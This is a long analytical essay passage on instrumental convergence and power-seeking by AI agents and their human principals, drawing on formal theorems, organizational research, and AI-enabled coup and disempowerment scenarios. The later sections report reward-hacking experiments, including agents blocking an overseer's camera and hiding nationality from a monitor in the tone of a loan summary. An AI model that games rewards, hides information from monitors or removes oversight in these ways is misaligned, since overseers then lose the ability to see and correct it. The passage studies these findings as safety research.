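Bellman's method needs someone to state what counts as a return. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what one can predict when nobody knows the aim. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model made of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next step matters, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

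POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ *V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

*V*\* is the highest discounted reward the agent can achieve, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't choose where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a single state, so its power is 1/2. The right room has two states, and the agent can settle in whichever is better, so its power is 2/3. In the left room, the agent can settle in only one of the two states and can visit the other at most every second step. The left room's power is 7/12 for a very patient agent. It rises to 2/3, the same as the right room's, as γ falls to 0, because an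 agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from being able to settle.

The proof that most aims favour the right works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then exchanging the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right strictly better. This pairs every aim that favours the left with one that favours the right, so among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the right as the left.

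Turner and colleagues prove a broader result for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. The best policies for such agents tend to lead towards larger sets of places where the agent can stay, and therefore away from shutdown. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to one final screen, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open. The best policy therefore keeps Pac-Man alive under most reward functions, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result for the two-room example, showing that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown, where the earlier proof guaranteed only half. It also extends the argument beyond optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, roughly those that someone can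 point at a different goal.

The original proofs cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They only conjecture that the argument extends from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. The best policy also does not always seek more power. In one environment they constructed, one route has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet the route with less power is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because keeping the extra option open requires a detour. Some of the behaviour the theory predicts is harmless. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because doing so closes off options.

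### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes what people infer from these proofs. Like Gallow, he distinguishes what would help an agent reach its goals from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

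He objects that the theorems don't show that agents will have disastrous goals, though resisting shutdown matters once an agent is pursuing one. Power in Turner's sense is just a good position for achieving one's aims, and an agent might want it in order to save whales or drink green tea.

His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can move about freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, and the theorem implies that going there tends to be best. Accepting this conclusion would give us an easy way to prevent power-seeking. One could reply that a clever agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this means giving up the practice of counting states, which the argument against shutdown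 relied on.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A man might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to having those values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't bring him closer. Likewise, an AI system that prefers to be shut down isn't lucky to have that preference just because most rearrangements of its values would remove it. The likelihood of its having other values depends on how its developers trained it, which the model doesn't include.

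Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this last point. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some rearrangements likelier than others, but add that good rewards may be hard to specify. Dreamland is the more damaging objection, because it applies to any result that depends on counting options. If the delivery company's owner could retire to any of a thousand almost identical beach huts, counting her options would favour retirement, but nobody would predict from this that she will retire.

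### What carries over to a principal

The theory largely fits the difference between agents and principals. Turner and colleagues observe that if rewards are equally random across states, an agent with a discount factor γ of 0 is as likely to go left as right. A bounded agent whose score ignores everything after its task is similarly indifferent to the company's future. The company's owner has a γ well above 0, so the tendency to prefer larger sets of options applies to her choice of tasks. However, a bounded agent can also have a use for power before its task ends, as in the hide-and-seek game.

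The owner's skill matters too. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an enormous number of possible actions, only two of which lead to the most promising places. An agent that hasn't discovered those two actions gains little from being near those places, so they define a version of power that depends on the best policy an agent actually knows. By this definition, AI agents can increase the owner's power before she acquires anything new. A licence to operate in the next town is worth little to her if she can't staff a route there, but it is worth more once agents can plan the route and recruit the drivers.

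But she wants profit, an aim that is neither unknown nor random, so Thorstad's objection to rearranged values applies in full. The theorem is also unnecessary in her case, because one can ask directly whether a depot would bring more profit, as in the four-round example. The theorems would be most useful for predicting what a large and mixed set of principals will do, but people's aims aren't a random sample of all possible aims, and many people want a quiet life.

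In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a partial defence that needs fewer assumptions. He was replying to Gallow and to a 2024 version of Thorstad's argument, before the 2026 text appeared, but his paper bears on the same objections. He drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards at every step. Instead, his agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. A *lottery* is a set of probabilities for those outcomes, and a position gives more power if it makes more lotteries available. Tarsney then considers agents whose preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

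Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Dreamland doesn't undermine these two results, because they compare the same outcomes without relabelling them. A place for counting sheep offers none of what the rooms offer, so it doesn't qualify as a larger version of them. Dreamland is a problem for Tarsney's broader definitions, which allow relabelling.

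His account explains why almost any principal would welcome certain leftovers of a task. An owner with cash left over on Friday can still do everything she could have done without it, because she could give the cash away. Free information can't shrink her options either, because she can ignore it. If an agent that fills vans also records which customers pay late, that record is useful whether the owner wants to expand the business or sell it.

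Most choices involve giving something up, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds every outcome good except one prefers the first position, because its chance of a good outcome is 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 there and 1/3 in the first.

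Principals differ in the same way. An owner who mainly wants to avoid bankruptcy will buy insurance and keep cash reserves. One who cares only about winning the hospital contract will risk the reserves to get it. Both are gathering power of some kind, but these theorems give no reason to predict that they will gather the same kind.

Tarsney thinks the general argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. That position serves nearly every aim better than most other positions do. He expects the argument to predict relatively little in a world with many competing actors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a carefree private life. The delivery company and, for now, most principals are in the second kind of world.

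In these models, one person's power also need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they proposed. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He expects that people with conflicting aims who won't defer to one another will have to compete for power, but he leaves the formal question open.

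### Capabilities that no single agent has

While all of these results are about what someone has reason to do, a theorem in Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) is about what becomes possible when separately harmless capabilities are combined. The paper models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules by which certain capabilities together produce another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything you can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

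The proof needs three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, under which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Only *f* is forbidden. An agent that has only *u*₁ can't use the rule, so its closure is just *u*₁ and it is safe. The same holds for an agent that has only *u*₂. If the two agents combine their capabilities, the rule applies and they reach *f*. The pair is therefore unsafe even though each agent passes a safety check on its own.

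The word "together" in the rule matters because, if every rule had a single prerequisite, one agent alone could reach anything the pair could, and checking the agents separately would be enough. Cosimo Spera, the sole author, works at a company and has a provisional patent on the methods. He concedes that the mathematical observation is not new, since logicians know it from systems of rules and security researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions let someone do what no single permission allows. He claims that it matters for the way people now assemble AI agents. He reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded runs of software using several tools, taken from two public collections, contained a step that required several earlier capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure suggests that such combinations are common but does not measure how often they are dangerous.

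The theorem concerns ability. It does not imply that the agents or their principal have a reason to seek *f*, and a principal could assemble the pair by accident. But it applies to a sequence of tasks, because in Spera's model a capability stays available once someone has it. The two agents never have to interact. If one leaves *u*₁ with the owner on Monday and another leaves *u*₂ with her on Thursday, she can reach *f* on Friday. But if *u*₁ is a temporary permission that expires when Monday's task ends, she never has both at once. Ending an agent's task is therefore not enough to keep the two capabilities apart, and someone must also take back or delete what the agent leaves behind.

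Spera also proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their joint capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, so an approver would have to check for these. Such a set leads to a forbidden capability but would not if any one capability were removed from it. He claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is "coNP-complete", which would make it very hard in general. This appears to be a mistake, because his own fast procedure for computing a closure settles the question when run on the whole set and then again with each capability left out in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, however, because there can be a great many.

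An approver who sees only the next request can't make this check, because whether to approve *u*₂ depends on whether the owner still has *u*₁, perhaps from a task that somebody else approved months earlier. The approver needs a record of what past tasks left behind, and needs to know the rules and the forbidden capabilities in advance. The model assumes both are known, but people in a company would have to work them out and could miss a combination.

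## Evidence from organizations: whether different aims lead to the same means

An approver who could spot every dangerous combination of capabilities would still work for someone whose aims decide which tasks come up for approval. The formal results can't show what those aims lead to. But sociologists and economists were studying principals decades before AI agents existed, and their work bears on whether organizations with different purposes pursue the same means.

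### Dependence as a reason to gather means

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out *resource dependence theory* in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organization needs things that others control, such as money, materials, customers or permits, and whoever controls them can make demands. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that organizations therefore try to depend less on others or gain some hold over those they depend on. If the delivery company buys all its fuel from one dealer, the dealer can raise the price or insist on earlier payment. The owner could invite the dealer onto her board, install her own tank or buy the dealer's business. Hospitals and universities depend on others too, so the theory applies whatever an organization is for. It is the closest counterpart to instrumental convergence in the study of organizations.

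Hillman, Withers and Collins's review *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) lists the five responses to dependence that Pfeffer and Salancik proposed: mergers, joint ventures and other ties between organizations, board appointments, political action, and changes of chief executive. Drees and Heugens (2013), in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, pooled the results of 157 tests according to the published abstract, or 147 according to the accepted manuscript, the source of the figures below. They collected correlations between an organization's dependence on others and its use of five arrangements: shared directors (*interlocks*), alliances, joint ventures, mergers, and in-sourcing (making what it used to buy). They then asked whether these arrangements went with more *autonomy*, the freedom to decide without outside interference.

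| Arrangement | Link from dependence to the arrangement | Link from the arrangement to autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocks | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | none detectable |
| In-sourcing | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.09 | none detectable |

Each figure is the change in one quantity, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the other, after allowing for factors such as the organization's size and age. All the links from dependence run in the direction the theory predicts, but all are weak. The plain correlations between dependence and the five arrangements range from 0.08 to 0.17. Squared, they show that dependence accounts for at most 3 per cent of the variation in each arrangement. Drees and Heugens call the effects small by the usual standards but add that other large theories of organizations do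 no better.

The right-hand column matters more for the question of power. Buying another company makes the buyer larger but not measurably freer, probably because the money is hard to get back and the purchase creates new obligations. An alliance is easier to leave. If power means having options, a principal can grow without gaining much of it. Drees and Heugens also note that many mergers happen because of a chief executive's pride or hope of personal gain. Such growth serves the executive's aim but may not serve the company's.

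These studies are a weak test of convergence between different aims. Drees and Heugens measured performance by profits and market value, which suggests that most of the organizations were businesses and so wanted much the same thing. Their five arrangements also leave out political action, the response closest to power in the everyday sense. The theory is also loose. Critics have called it an "appealing metaphor", and Wry and colleagues (2013) found some merit in the charge in *More than a Metaphor*, a systematic analysis of how management scholars use the theory. The evidence supports the modest claim that organizations that depend on others do somewhat more to secure what they need.

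### A charity that outlived its aim

An organization whose aim can be completed is a more interesting test. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity famous for its March of Dimes fundraising, was founded in 1938 to fight polio. In 1955 a very large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The sociologist David Sills had been studying the foundation's local chapters, and in *The Volunteers* (1957) he wrote that such an organization was likely to find a new purpose once its original one was nearly achieved. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects and arthritis, and it continues today as the March of Dimes.

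The case supports the view that organizations tend to survive, but instrumental convergence is a poor explanation for the foundation's survival. Bostrom expects an agent to protect its final goals as well as itself. The foundation instead survived by giving up the goal it was built for, and continuing to operate did little to reduce polio once the vaccine had largely controlled the disease.

The people in the organization explain more of its move to a new cause. Employees had careers there. Sills found that volunteers had joined for various reasons, and only some because polio had touched their own lives. The others could accept a different disease as the cause. A nationwide network of people who know how to raise money is also useful for almost any cause, so it was easy to redirect.

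A single case can't show how common this is, and researchers hear more about organizations that last than about those that close. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, dwindled after the US government introduced Social Security. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger described in 1955 how the remaining organization drifted towards social activities.

If the foundation had worked through bounded agents instead of chapters, far fewer people would have had a stake in keeping it alive. An agent that has finished its task doesn't lobby for another one. The head of such a charity could close or redirect it more easily. So human staff can both drive open-ended behaviour and restrain it, and replacing them removes some of both effects.

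### Owners who want to stay small

Most people who start a business don't seem to want it to keep expanding. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used an American survey that screened 31,845 people in 2005 and found 1,214 who were setting up a firm. Interviewers asked whether they wanted the business to be "as large as possible" or a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. Only 24.3 per cent chose the first. The median respondent expected to have four employees after five years, and three-quarters expected ten or fewer.

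When people starting businesses were asked for up to two reasons, 50.5 per cent gave an answer such as flexible hours or being their own boss, and only 34.1 per cent mentioned income. In the other data that Hurst and Pugsley examined, most surviving small businesses started small and stayed small, which is consistent with these answers. They may have stayed small partly because some kinds of business, such as insurance agencies, work well at a small scale and gain little from growing.

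This counts against the assumption that principals have open-ended aims, since roughly three-quarters of these founders resemble the owner in the four-round example who was content with 40.

The survey also gives some reason to soften the conclusion, because being one's own boss is very close to what Drees and Heugens mean by autonomy. A plumber who turns down a partnership to keep control of his schedule is protecting his options, even though his firm doesn't grow. People with different aims may therefore converge on independence more than on firm size.

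The question's wording also tied size to the work of managing employees. Someone who dreads hiring, payroll and quarrels over holidays could sensibly reject a firm of thirty people and still welcome thirty agents. A founder who wanted free afternoons might instead use the agents to get more of them. A survey from 2006 can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a lot because cheap agents might lead some contented owners to expand and leave others as they were.

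### Which principals will command the most agents

Counting owners weights them equally, but agents will be spread unequally among them. Hurst and Pugsley report that about 6 million American firms had paid employees in 2007. The 90 per cent with fewer than 20 employees accounted for about 20 per cent of employment and 15 per cent of sales. Unless agents become almost free to run, the principals with the most revenue will be able to commission the most.

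Wanting to grow also matters, because a minority of owners who want to grow can run a large majority of the agents. Suppose that 24 of every 100 owners want the largest business they can get and run 50 agents each, while the other 76 run two each (the numbers of agents are invented). The 24 then run 1,200 of the 1,352 agents, or about 89 per cent. Something similar already happens with jobs. A relatively small number of firms created almost all the jobs in American retailing's unusually fast job creation between 2003 and 2005.

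The evidence gives less support to the idea that competition will soon drive out owners who want to stay small. Of the 162 founders in the survey whose businesses still had revenue in 2010, 28.3 per cent had wanted the largest possible firm when they started, compared with 24.3 per cent of the whole group. With so few survivors, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. These owners seem to last about as well as the others. Their share of the economy may shrink because other firms expand, but that takes longer and depends on whether those firms still have room to grow.

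### The people who could refuse

A principal with large ambitions has always needed other people to carry them out, and those people could refuse, leak or leave. If the delivery company's owner wanted to steal a rival's customer list, somebody would have to take it, somebody else would have to load it into the booking system, and the dispatchers would wonder why strangers were suddenly calling.

Staff have sometimes decided large events by refusing to cooperate. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, special forces did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within days. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew it.

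This limit is stronger when a project needs more people. Suppose a project needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *q* of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that it goes ahead is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1 per cent, a project that needs 100 people goes ahead about 37 per cent of the time, and one that needs 10 goes ahead about 90 per cent of the time. A principal who replaces 90 of the 100 people with agents that never refuse removes most of the risk that someone will stop the project, without persuading anyone.

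Real refusals aren't independent, and refusal is an unreliable limit. People go along with things they think wrong because they are afraid, need the wages or believe what the boss tells them, and large frauds and atrocities have had many participants. Refusal stops good projects as well as bad ones. But it comes from people who do not share all of the principal's aims, so it provides a check that the principal's own approval of a task cannot.

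Agents might refuse too, if their developers train them to. Their lack of independence could help, since a thousand copies of a model that declines to steal customer lists prevent the theft much more reliably than a thousand employees with mixed feelings about it. But a developer who removes the refusal removes it from every copy at once.

### Seizing power with obedient agents

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to governments in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seized power in the past needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the state running, and this dependence restrained them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could do this work instead. They worry about three developments. Leaders might build AI workforces that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or the institution. Someone might train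 AI systems to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group. And a small group might get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at skills such as weapons design, strategy or hacking.

The AI in the first and third of these cases can be perfectly obedient. Even the secretly loyal system is doing what somebody trained it to do, so the danger comes from the principal. The paper therefore recommends that developers make systems that refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and that several parties have access to the most powerful capabilities.

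The argument needs agents that can replace people in almost every role that matters, including roles involving physical force. Software can plan the occupation of a capital, but people or machines have to staff the checkpoints, and armies change their equipment slowly. If a plotter still needs a few thousand soldiers, any of them could refuse. Rivals would also have AI, so the argument is most convincing when one group is far ahead of everyone else, which is why exclusive access is on the authors' list.

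A contributor to a discussion of the report on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI risk, raised a different difficulty. A plotter has to trust the AI to take power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time, so the attempt could make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The contributor added that if the systems did hand power back to the plotter, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. This might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups are not known for caution, so the difficulty mainly affects who ends up in charge.

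Seizing a government also differs from a firm's endless growth because it has a definite end, so it could be a bounded aim, even a single very large task. Keeping power afterwards is open-ended and would involve a long series of ordinary assignments, such as monitoring opponents, drafting decrees or rewarding supporters.

### Losing influence without a plotter

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers needed writers and readers. As AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects also spread, because those who gain economically can use the money to influence laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues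 hold that if present trends and incentives continue, this could end in an existential catastrophe, even without a single transformative advance in AI or an openly hostile system.

No one in this account has to want power over others. The delivery company's owner replaces her dispatchers because agents are cheaper. The dispatchers can no longer threaten to strike, and they spend less in the town's shops, whose owners have replaced staff for the same reason. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts such risks by type, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, none of which causes a single decisive event. In its version of the path, widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs, and then people cannot afford basic needs.

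So this outcome doesn't require instrumental convergence. Even if most principals were like the founders who wanted to stay small, their separate decisions to save on wages could weaken everyone's ability to refuse.

There are good reasons to doubt that the process would run so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. But AI development depends on power stations, chip factories, paying customers and governments that tolerate it, and large numbers of people who had just lost their livelihoods could disrupt any of these while they could still vote and block roads.

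People also have influence that doesn't come from their work. Pensioners in many democracies do well politically, although few of them have an employer to strike against. People who lost their jobs would still have their shares, property and legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments respect these rights partly because ignoring them has harmed governments, and that it would harm them less if they no longer needed their citizens' labor or taxes. Neither side can point to a modern country that has stopped needing its population, so the disagreement rests on guesses about how much political power depends on habit and how much on leverage.

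Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, extend the worry to the principal herself. A system that tries to satisfy people's intentions also influences those intentions, and the easiest way to satisfy someone may be to narrow what she asks for. They simulated simple decision-makers who received truthful, non-coercive recommendations from a system that learned from reward. The recommendations still reduced the range of choices, and when the system could affect values, it changed them drastically even where its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Unlike the simulated decision-makers, people get bored, argue with friends and distrust software, so the result shows a mechanism but not how strong it would be in people. But if the mechanism operates in people, an owner who follows her agents' suggestions for years may become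 less able to refuse a task she would once have thought foolish.

### Carrying the evidence over to AI agents

Evidence about human organizations applies best to the motives of firms that use AI agents, and poorly to how far those firms will act on them. A delivery company has a reason to secure its fuel supply if a dealer can raise the price, whether drivers or agents do the work. But every merger and alliance that Drees and Heugens counted took executives and lawyers months to arrange, and people inside each organization could object. The weak correlations may partly reflect those obstacles, in which case agents that reduced them would strengthen the correlations. They may also reflect principals who didn't much care about dependence, in which case agents would change little. The data are consistent with both explanations.

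External limits would remain even if staff could no longer refuse, and organizations provide some direct evidence of how such limits work. Drees and Heugens compared American firms across periods of different competition policy. After the authorities tightened their merger guidelines in 1992, dependent firms went on merging about as readily as before, but the mergers became less profitable. The link between dependence and other ties grew stronger, by 0.19 for interlocks, 0.11 for alliances and 0.10 for joint ventures. Laws passed in 1950 and 1976 had no such effect. Much else changed in the 1990s, so the guidelines may not be the only cause. Still, one would expect this pattern if principals want a secure position and don't much mind how they get it. A regulator who watches only one route may find that firms use the others more, and an owner with enough AI agents could explore all of them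 at the same time.

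## Controlled experiments with short-sighted learners and repeated tasks

Researchers can train the same software several times and change only what happens between its tasks, whereas nobody can rerun a company's history with agents in place of employees. An *outer loop* is whatever trains, selects or replaces systems between one task and the next. In the delivery company, the owner does this when she drops one agent, rewrites another's instructions and orders the next job. Researchers have put much simpler outer loops around systems that look one step ahead or do one small job at a time, and recorded how the loop and the systems behave together.

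### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Designers usually reward an AI system for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system sometimes scores well in a way they would have rejected had they understood it, which is called *reward hacking*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mainly studies *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two steps. This resembles Spera's pair of harmless capabilities, except that training finds the combination.

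MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the sum in Bellman's equation, the immediate reward plus the continuation value. MONA trains it to choose, in state *s*, the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval term replaces the continuation value with the overseer's forecast, and the agent gets no credit for what happens later. It therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that it could exploit in its next step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it still has an incentive to convince the overseer that a bad action is good.

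The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same reward at each step and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. In one environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It got a high measured score but did badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA model got a lower measured score but did better on the held-out tests.

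In another environment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only its rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training rarely set off the monitor but scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as the legitimate information allowed.

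The remaining environment was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera and score twice. Blocking the camera is the closest thing to gathering power in these experiments, because it removes the overseer's means of ending the game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated rates from data that the DeepMind team had released for a neural-network version of the game. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Because the data came from the original team, these figures confirm what it reported but don't test it independently.

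The language-model environments had only two steps each. The researchers also told the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which they think subtly affected what it learned. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because short-sighted training also prevents an agent from finding excellent strategies that its overseer can't foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

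### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues then changed where the approval came from in the loan environment. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen model, let it decide on the loan, and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewrite. The agent still optimized only its own step, but it soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. The frozen model picked this up, and nationality affected the decisions again. Short-sighted training had removed the agent's reason to cooperate with its own later step, but the agent still had a reason to influence whoever acted next when the result came back as a reward.

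They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on the outcome. In the safest and most restrictive, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the job herself. She could instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which gives the agent more freedom. She could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and expect a high score, and she would then unknowingly reward the trick. Less safe still, she could finish the job in a simulator, or have the agent finish it there, and reward the simulated result. Waiting for the real outcome and rewarding that is ordinary reinforcement learning.

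A principal who revises her agents' instructions based on results is close to that last arrangement. Suppose one of the delivery company's agents writes a short profile of each new business customer and another sets credit terms from the profile. The owner has told both to ignore which part of town the customer is in. She can't read every profile, so each quarter she keeps whichever version of the profile-writing instructions led to the fewest unpaid bills. If a customer's part of town predicts late payment, she will tend to keep versions that produce profiles whose tone reveals it, although neither agent plans beyond its own task and she never meant to break her own rule. Her selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning, because she compares only a few versions a year, while a training run makes a great many small updates. A software company that tunes its agents on results from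 thousands of customers like her comes closer to the experiment.

This result is also relevant to Christiano's worry that correcting an AI system with late evidence would lengthen its horizon. It shows that feedback from outcomes can undo the effect of short-sighted training, but it doesn't show an agent acquiring long-term goals, since influencing the next decision was enough.

MONA limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see, so an owner who sees value in collecting her rivals' customer data will train an agent to collect it.

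Heath also tried to fill in part of the ranking between exact approval and real outcomes by replacing the exact approval in the grid game with approval from small models trained to predict intended and cheating behaviour. His best version produced no reward hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. He attributes the poor performance to too little training, as he used 1,536 steps and the original work used about a million. An agent that mostly fails at the game has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe.

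### Selection among short-sighted learners

An earlier experiment shows that an outer loop can produce far-sighted behaviour without forecasting anything. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last round and what it does now:

| Last round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
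|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting gives the agent 1/2 more reward now than cooperating. But it lowers the next round's reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's discount factor to zero, so that only the present reward counted. Such an agent should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

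They then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems that trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, with small changes to their settings. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each still learned only from its present reward, but this outer loop of comparison and copying favored those that happened to cooperate, because they were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when the comparison came. Shorter intervals made cooperation more common by giving the outer loop more chances to select.

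Cooperation appeared even when the loop compared learners after every round, which a longer view can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also favoured cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so its present reward is probably higher. The same correlation between past and present moves could also mislead a learner with no outer loop. Also with a discount factor of zero, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move by averaging past rewards, kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. If the learner mostly repeats its last move, most of the times it cooperates come after cooperation, which pays 0, and many of the times it defects come after defection, which pays −1/2, so cooperating can look better. A designer therefore can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour just by setting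 the discount factor to zero.

Suppose the delivery company has twenty depots, each run by an agent scored on that day's earnings, and every month the owner copies the settings of the best four over the worst four. Servicing the vans lowers today's earnings and raises tomorrow's, so an agent that maximizes only today's earnings should skip it. But the depots where agents happen to service their vans will do better by the end of the month, and the owner's copying will spread the habit. In the four-round example of selling and expanding, the chain gathered capacity only after somebody put a value on it. Selection can similarly build capacity when nobody has worked out what it is worth.

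Krueger and colleagues treat the behaviour as a fault because the designers wanted a learner that does not try to influence its own future. The company's owner, however, would welcome it. Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefits of an investment go to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and a comparison after every round it still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. The company's equivalent would be to move the agents to a different depot every day, which an owner who wants her depots to grow has no reason to do.

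The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing a user an article raises that user's interest in similar articles, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing their interests and which of them return. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training learned faster and became more accurate, but they also shifted users' interests further and changed the mix of users faster. The population typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only once accuracy passed about 60 per cent, and less shift below that level.

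All of these systems were tiny. The prisoner's dilemma player, for example, had a single adjustable number. The recommender environment is designed so that it changes its users, so that experiment shows that selection can strengthen such an effect where one exists, but not how often real products have one.

### Repeated feedback without any retraining

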